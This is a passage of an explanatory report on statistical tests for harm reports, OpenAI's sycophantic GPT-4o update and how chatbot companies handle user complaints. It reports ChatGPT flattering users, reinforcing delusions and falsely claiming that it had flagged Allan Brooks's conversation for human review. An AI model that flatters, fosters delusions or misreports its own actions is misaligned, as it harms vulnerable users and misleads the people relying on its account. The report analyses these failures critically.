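### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

Dai and colleagues tried the test on the reports of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received after COVID-19 vaccinations. They entered the reports in the order they arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and used government figures to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. They set alpha at 0.1 and beta at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports.

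The betting test correctly flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With beta at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before US regulators authorised the vaccine for those aged 12 to 15.

These dates compare well with what happened at the time. The first reports of myocarditis after this type of vaccine came from Israel in April 2021, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) included the condition in an assessment of the vaccines' benefits and risks on 23 June.

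But the comparison is biased in the test's favour, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Dai and colleagues suggest that early case studies could have prompted the search, yet on the Israeli timeline those appeared after 23 March. Someone who didn't know which side effect to look for would have had to test many. With 1,000 possible side effects in each of the 29 groups, the alarm level would have been 12.6 instead of 5.7, so the test would have needed more than twice as much evidence. It might still have beaten the doctors, but nobody has tried it without choosing the side effect in advance.

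The order of the reports also mattered. The researchers shuffled them 100 times, and in about 80 of the shuffles the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports.

### Refused mortgages

In a second trial, Dai and colleagues studied what happens when many reports are mistaken. In 2021 the news site The Markup had found racial disparities in US mortgage decisions, even among applicants with low debt relative to their income. Dai and colleagues used 183,000 refused applications made to three large lenders in 2019 and simulated people reporting their refusals. They counted a refusal as harm only if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, but let other refused applicants report too. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

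The researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful pattern, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances reported, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the second, all refused applicants reported. The third reversed the rates in the first, so the people with the weakest grounds for complaint reported most often.

The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's average true relative risk in brackets.

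| Beta | Healthiest applicants report most | Everyone reports | Least healthy applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Even with the most misleading reports, the groups that the test flagged suffered at least 65% more harm on average. In the third pattern, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, so with a beta of 1.8 the formula would guarantee only that the relative risk was at least 0.67. The test did better than this because the underlying disparities were large, which an organisation couldn't count on in advance.

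A quicker test that relies on an approximation did worse in one case. With beta at 1.6 and the third pattern, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, hardly different from everyone else's, so choosing it for its speed could lead staff to investigate the wrong group.

A chatbot company that receives 80 reports a month would need about eight months to collect 638. A popular chatbot should receive far more reports, but its company may also have to check far more groups and kinds of harm.

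### What chatbot makers may not know

The vaccine test used official figures for who had been vaccinated. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, let alone their race or whether they have a disability, and some users lie. If teenagers in the invented case were 20% of users instead of 10%, their 40% of the reports would be twice their share of users instead of four times. Outside bodies would have to rely on surveys for these figures.

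Comparing the share of users harmed in each group can mislead even when the figures are correct. If teenagers hold twice as many conversations as adults, they have twice as many chances of a harmful one, though each conversation may be no more dangerous. A company could instead compare the share of each group's conversations that are harmful. This would show whether the chatbot treats teenagers worse, but not whether more of them come to harm.

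The company also needs an estimate of b, and readiness to report varies a great deal. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measured it for problems such as fallen trees in New York, using repeated reports of the same problem. Once a first report shows that a tree has fallen, the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people nearby report. If 100 fallen trees drew 50 further reports over a combined 500 days of waiting, people were reporting each tree about once every ten days. By this measure, some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, and richer areas and those with more graduates tended to be quicker.

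That method is hard to use for chatbots because usually only one person sees a harmful answer. It might work for a fault that many people see in the same form, such as a false statement in a search summary. For other faults, a company could survey users about the harms they have encountered and whether they reported them.

Defining the harm is harder still. The CDC's definition of a probable case of myocarditis requires at least one symptom, such as chest pain, and at least one abnormal test result, with no other identifiable cause, but there is no equivalent definition for a demeaning answer. In Kingsley and colleagues' study of image searches, people of marginalised genders were about 1.5 times as likely as others to see harm in pictures that showed only men as professors or doctors. If everyone who saw harm reported it, people of marginalised genders would send about 1.5 times as many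 reports per user about identical results. Whether that means they suffer more harm or report more readily depends on who defines harm, which can't be settled with a statistical test.

Grouping people by the product they received, rather than by their personal characteristics, avoids some of these problems. Dai and colleagues note that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. Similarly, a chatbot company could compare users of two versions of its model. The company knows how many people have each version, and if it assigns the versions at random and doesn't tell users which they have, both groups should be about equally willing to report problems. Comparing versions could also reveal a fault that harms all kinds of users equally. It would still miss problems with a version that flatters users so much that they stop complaining.

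Another option is to compare the kinds of harm each group reports, which doesn't require knowing the number of users. Drug-safety analysts do something similar when they check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common threshold is at least three cases and a share at least twice as large as for other drugs. Suppose 20 of 100 reports from teenagers concern self-harm, compared with 30 of 600 from adults. The shares are 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4. This ratio would stay the same if teenagers were twice as likely to report any kind of problem, but it could be high because teenagers rarely report other problems.

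### Campaigns, news coverage and duplicates

The betting test's guarantee against false alarms depends on reports being independent, meaning that one person's report doesn't make another's more likely. A coordinated campaign breaks this assumption. In the invented case, with the bet fixed at 1, nine teenage reports in a row would take the evidence from zero past the alarm level. Campaigners could also hide a problem, since about 33 false reports from people claiming to be adults would remove the same amount of evidence.

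VAERS faces this risk because anyone can file a report, and NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation* warns of large, coordinated efforts by anti-vaccine groups. A chatbot company is better protected if it attaches each report to the conversation in its own records, because campaigners then have to get the chatbot to produce something harmful. Campaigners who succeed have found a real fault, much as red teamers do, but they haven't shown how often ordinary users encounter it. The company should therefore investigate the fault but leave those reports out of the test.

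News coverage can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. In 2017 New Zealand switched about 45,000 patients to a different brand of an antidepressant. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) found that reports of side effects averaged 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 during newspaper coverage in 2018, and 79 during four months of television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. The researchers attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which expecting side effects makes people more likely to experience or notice them. The stories may also have prompted people with existing problems to report them, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

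A company that watched only the number of reports would have concluded that the drug had become 13 times as dangerous. Publicity has less effect on comparisons between groups. Women sent 79% of the reports around the time of the television coverage and made up about 65% of the patients, so their share of reports was only 1.2 times their share of patients. But a news story about chatbots harming teenagers would probably bring in disproportionately more reports about teenagers. An AI company should then check whether teenagers already stood out in reports from before the story.

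A reporting system can also cause this problem itself. In their later work on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues mention publishing interim results to encourage people to contribute. This might well increase the number of reports, but people who have just read that a group is at risk are no longer reporting independently.

Duplicates are a more ordinary problem. If a teenager, a parent and a teacher all report the same conversation, the evidence grows by 1.85 instead of the 0.615 that one report would add. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, held 44 million reports in January 2026. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* estimates that 2.5% of reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, with higher rates of 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published articles. The most serious and best-known cases are therefore the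 most likely to be counted twice.

Software can find many duplicate reports. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares reports that share a drug and a broad type of side effect. It gives more weight to rare matches, so two reports that mention the same unusual drug are more likely to be flagged as duplicates than two that mention paracetamol. For vaccines, 92% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates, and it found at least 80% of known ones. For other drugs, only 54% of flagged pairs were real duplicates, so an organisation that deleted one report from every pair would lose a good deal of real evidence.

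An outside body that collects reports about chatbots could have serious difficulty telling repeated reports of one conversation from reports of separate conversations, because a common fault produces similar reports. If a chatbot tells ten people to stop taking their medication, they may describe it in nearly the same words. The company can avoid most of this confusion by matching the conversations' identification numbers, and it could share those numbers with the outside body without sharing the text.

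Drug-safety analysts also consider more than the number of reports. VigiBase's managers have a scoring method called vigiRank, whose criteria include how complete and recent the reports are and how many countries they come from. A local campaign or news story is less likely to explain five detailed reports from five countries than ten brief ones from a single city.

An alarm from any of these methods is a reason to investigate. According to NewsGuard, when VAERS reports suggest a problem, US health agencies can check the medical records of 12 million people, including those who never reported anything. A chatbot company could similarly take random samples of conversations from the flagged group and from other users, have raters judge them without knowing which group they came from, and compare the rates of harm. The result would not depend on who had chosen to report.

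## What companies do with the reports

A company can have good evidence of a fault and still leave it in place. Some of OpenAI's testers thought something was wrong with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release in April 2025. The company released it anyway and withdrew it within days, after users complained. Weeks later, Allan Brooks reported a similar fault in detail, and support staff responded by telling him how to change his settings.

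### The warning before release

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later. The longer one describes how the company updates its models. Several reward signals steer the model during training by scoring answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model uses memory and included more recent data.

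OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks:

- Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results.
- The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had people researching related problems such as emotional reliance.
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on separate groups of people. Their votes, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use suggested that they liked it.
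- Experienced staff chatted with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

When favourable numbers conflicted with a few people's impressions, OpenAI relied on the numbers, and has since called that the wrong decision.

Employees later described a more specific warning. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the updated model went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem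 without recording it as a test result. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the release could have learned about this specific problem, rather than only that the model felt slightly off.

This is good evidence that paid experts can spot a subtle fault before the public does. But the only evidence they had against the A/B test's measurements was their own judgement.

### Why approval hid the fault

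OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes score them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight given to the votes, the combined scores are:

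honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer wins as long as w, the new signal's weight, is below one third. At a weight of 20%, it scores 0.74 against 0.66 for the flattering answer, so an engineer who tested this change would see no problem. If a second new signal favours flattery just as strongly and also gets a weight of 20%, the two have a combined weight of 40%. The flattering answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.68, though neither change alone would have caused this.

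The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training, because OpenAI relied partly on users' votes for both. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to pass.

An average can also hide a serious harm that affects few conversations. Suppose 80% of votes on the old version are thumbs-up, and 1% of votes come from conversations about something dangerous, such as stopping medication. If the new version gets 85% approval in ordinary conversations and none in dangerous ones, overall approval still rises to about 84%. In practice, some users in the dangerous conversations would probably give the new version a thumbs-up, as Sharma and colleagues' findings on Claude suggest.

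*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Meta has also tried training chatbots on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers wanted to increase engagement, or how much people use the characters. They trained small models to predict five reactions: another message within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback.

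These reactions remained "inherently noisy" even after extensive filtering, so Meta used predicted reactions only in a supporting role. It took its main reward signal from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers, because it could control the quality and mix of their judgements. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such reactions well in this kind of training.

Noise from people pressing the wrong button at random largely cancels out over millions of votes. OpenAI's problem was a widespread liking for flattery, and more votes only make a model better at satisfying that preference. Trained annotators are a good remedy for noise, but they may do less about flattery, particularly at Meta, where they ranked answers by how engaging they were.

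At one stage of training, Meta uses software to pick out good answers to real users' messages, and the next version of the model learns from them. Of the five predictions, the software ended up using only whether the user would continue and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Meta dropped thumbs-down votes and written feedback, where one would expect to find most complaints. Complaints could still have an effect, because Meta changed the questions it asked annotators in response to online feedback and failures it had seen, but the automated selection relied on approval. If complaints are a better guide to faults than praise is to safety, as the research on user feedback suggests, a company looking for harm should rely mainly on complaints instead.

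Meta tested each new version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it tested this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Those are large gains by Meta's own measure, but a week is too short to reveal some harms. Brooks was absorbed in his conversation with ChatGPT for about three weeks, and a model trained to predict whether he would reply within ten minutes would have scored much of that time as a success.

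### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed the model's insincere flattery (Constellation Research, *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday had concluded that it was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Dai and colleagues describe a slower response, taking about a week.

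OpenAI was watching several signals at once, so its timeline doesn't show how much the complaints contributed. But nearly all of its measurements before release had been favourable. The company changed its mind because of something it learned over that weekend, most likely the public complaints.

The episode involved two of the main ways a company can respond to a report. The table compares them with the others.

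| Response | How quickly it can work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output with a classifier | As the output appears, once the classifier exists | It stops only what the classifier recognises |
| Redirect a sensitive conversation | During the conversation | Software must first recognise that the conversation is sensitive |
| Change the system prompt | Within hours, as on that Sunday night | The model's training still pushes it towards the old behaviour |
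| Restore an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and users lose the update's improvements |
| Retrain the model | Usually weeks | The new version may have new faults |
| Do nothing | Immediately | Users can't tell a considered decision from neglect |

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and a router that redirects sensitive conversations. It is harder to tell how long retraining takes, but Meta produced 15 model versions in about 20 months, or one about every six weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, or one about every ten weeks. A harmful answer that only retraining can fix may therefore affect users for a month or two after the company accepts that it is a fault.

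A company is sometimes right not to act on a report, for example when the user has misread an answer or when a fix would make the chatbot refuse many reasonable requests.

Restoring the old version in April worked because the worst of the flattery was new, but it couldn't remove an older tendency. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. Brooks's delusion developed in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

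OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could in future block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to let some users volunteer to try updates early, add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even small updates, with their known limitations. In its earlier statement, it had also promised changes to training and more ways for users to give feedback.

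These are sensible responses to what went wrong. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off now has a stated rule to appeal to, which the testers in April lacked. But nearly all of the promises in the longer account concern what happens before a release. There is no promise to answer people who report harm, or to make sure that reports about a model already in use reach the staff who train it, both of which Brooks needed.

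### What happened to Brooks's report

Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, and it gave convincing answers. It said that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or check whether other software has flagged a conversation.

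A false confirmation like this is worse than no answer, because someone who believes it has no reason to look for the real reporting channel. Brooks was suspicious enough to keep going. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died that April believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A company could also have the chatbot link to the report form whenever a user asks to report something. Frik and colleagues found that some of the eBay users they interviewed expected to be able to report a problem in the chat, so at least some people would look for the link there.

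Brooks then wrote to support, describing severe psychological harm and his fear that others might not escape in time. He said ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and had urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. He received an automated screening message, then personal replies that never discussed what had happened.

Support staff treated Brooks's complaint first as a question about personalisation and then as one about factual errors, both common topics for which a support team will have standard answers. Better training might have helped, and so might software. Adler later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and they repeatedly flagged them. This doesn't show that OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time, but it is strong evidence that software could detect the fault.

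Running classifiers on every reported conversation would take little computing because there are so few of them, and the flags should be correct much more often than when the same classifiers search all conversations. The classifier in the earlier example catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. When only one conversation in 1,000 was harmful, about 7% of its flags were correct. If 200 of 1,000 reported conversations were harmful, it would flag 156 of those and 8 of the other 800, so about 95% of its flags would be correct.

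The real figure would be lower, because harmless conversations that upset someone enough to report them probably look more like harmful ones. The classifier would also miss 44 harmful conversations, so staff should use it to decide which reports to read first, not which to discard. Even so, a support worker who saw several alarms beside Brooks's email would have had a strong reason to pass it on.

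### Who reads the reports

People can flag material in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's web form. OpenAI says in its European transparency report for 2024 that the buttons in ChatGPT are for flagging items that may be illegal or may break its terms. Automated systems and a trained team of experts review reports of problematic content, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

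Those categories suit material that a user is responsible for. OpenAI can stop distributing a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that someone has built for others to use) if it finds a problem with it. The builder can then change the instructions or appeal. No outside builder can correct a fault in ChatGPT itself, so the report has to reach the right people inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's procedure for users who may be violent is much more developed. In its community safety statement of April 2026, OpenAI says its reviewers can also consider a person's behaviour over time. They can ban the person's other accounts as well, and the person can appeal. The most serious cases go to further investigation under structured criteria, and OpenAI tells the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may also notify parents who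 have linked their account to the teenager's.

That statement is about violence, so it unsurprisingly sets out no similar steps for an answer that harms the user. But its process is a useful template for reports of psychological harm, which could also have written criteria, a more senior reviewer and a right of appeal. The final stage would be a decision about the AI model instead of the user's account.

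Staffing would have to match the volume of reports. According to an article on OpenAI's review team carried by the Pulitzer Center, one reviewer, whom it calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI has far more contractors on Project Lily, which Cox revealed, but those contractors rate answers.

Software may be a better way to get information about problems in conversations to the people who train the model. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look for faults in the model's behaviour across millions of conversations. For each fault, a judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. The judges found problems that users had complained about, others that showed only in a change of tone, and some that users didn't appear to notice.

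Because the judges start from the effect on the user, they can find harms that OpenAI's written rules don't clearly cover. This approach would suit Brooks's case better than a queue for reports of rule-breaking. But the published examples are successes, so they don't show how often the judges miss something. Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge similar to the chatbot may also miss the same problems the chatbot does.

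### Why good evidence stalls

OpenAI had already heard about similar conversations when Brooks wrote to the company. In March 2025, executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory chats, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which comes from the same investigation as the employees' account of the April release. That month, researchers also published troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users, from a study OpenAI had done with MIT.

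The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected.

How much evidence a company needs should depend on the action it is considering, even if the critics were right about the study's quality, as they may have been. Suggesting that users take a break is inexpensive and easy to reverse, though it annoys some people, so a weak study and a handful of worrying emails could justify trying it. Withdrawing a model that 500 million people use each week should require more evidence. A company that demands the same standard of proof for every change will take as long to adopt minor precautions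 as major ones.

In the April release, the testers' impressions also carried less weight than measurements that everyone could see. In both cases, the people with the safety concern had to persuade colleagues who were responsible for the product. Few user reports will be as strong as an internal study or an expert tester's opinion, so a report that has to persuade such colleagues probably has little chance unless many other reports support it.

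OpenAI eventually acted on these problems. The MIT lab behind the earlier study found that a newer model did significantly better in conversations that simulated mental health crises. The improvement suggests that the company could reduce this kind of harm once it prioritized it, which makes the months of delay harder to excuse.

### What companies could publish

Outsiders know about the GPT-4o decision because OpenAI explained it and employees talked to journalists. They know about Brooks because he kept his emails and shared them. Neither is a dependable way to learn what usually happens to a report.

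Companies' own publications are only a partial substitute. Adler has called for AI companies to disclose more, but he warns, in a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, that they are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Laws require some disclosure, but mostly about particular categories of content. For example, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* describes duties concerning illegal content and content harmful to children. A lawful conversation that reinforces an adult's delusion would probably fall outside both categories.

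Companies have reasonable arguments for saying little about how they handle reports. Reports can contain very private conversations, so OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to them. Publishing details of how software detects abuse could help people evade detection. A company with hundreds of millions of users also can't write a personal reply to everyone who sends a report.

Privacy and security are good reasons to withhold transcripts and detection thresholds but weak reasons to withhold totals. An attacker would learn almost nothing if a company published how many reports of harmful answers it received, how long it took for a person to read them, what share staff could confirm and what share led to a change.

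The argument from volume is stronger, but rough arithmetic suggests it has limits. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week and pressed thumbs-down in about 0.16% of conversations, the rate among users of Tencent's Yuanbao. OpenAI would receive roughly 800,000 dislikes a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 1,700 full-time staff.

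But only 0.9% of the disliked Yuanbao conversations involved safety or a refusal to help. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 7,200 such dislikes a week, which 15 people could read. With ten conversations per user, it would need about 150 people. The true number could be much higher, because the Yuanbao researchers had already removed harmful conversations from their sample, and software would make mistakes in picking out the serious cases. Still, a company that employs thousands of contractors could probably afford to have a person read every report that looks serious.

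Companies could automate most replies. They could send a message with a reference number, then a notice when someone has reviewed the report. This would be inexpensive, and users could quote the number if they wrote again. CCDH's researchers heard back about at most one of their 20 reports and couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the rest.

Outsiders can also test whether reports lead to changes, even if the company publishes nothing. A research group could collect 200 prompts that reliably produce harmful answers, report a random half of them, and try all 200 again two months later. If 50 of the reported faults had disappeared but only 25 of the unreported ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test would tend to understate the effect of reporting, because one repair may also fix similar faults that nobody reported. The researchers would have to exclude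 from the test any fault too dangerous to keep quiet about for two months, and report the remaining 100 as soon as the test was over.
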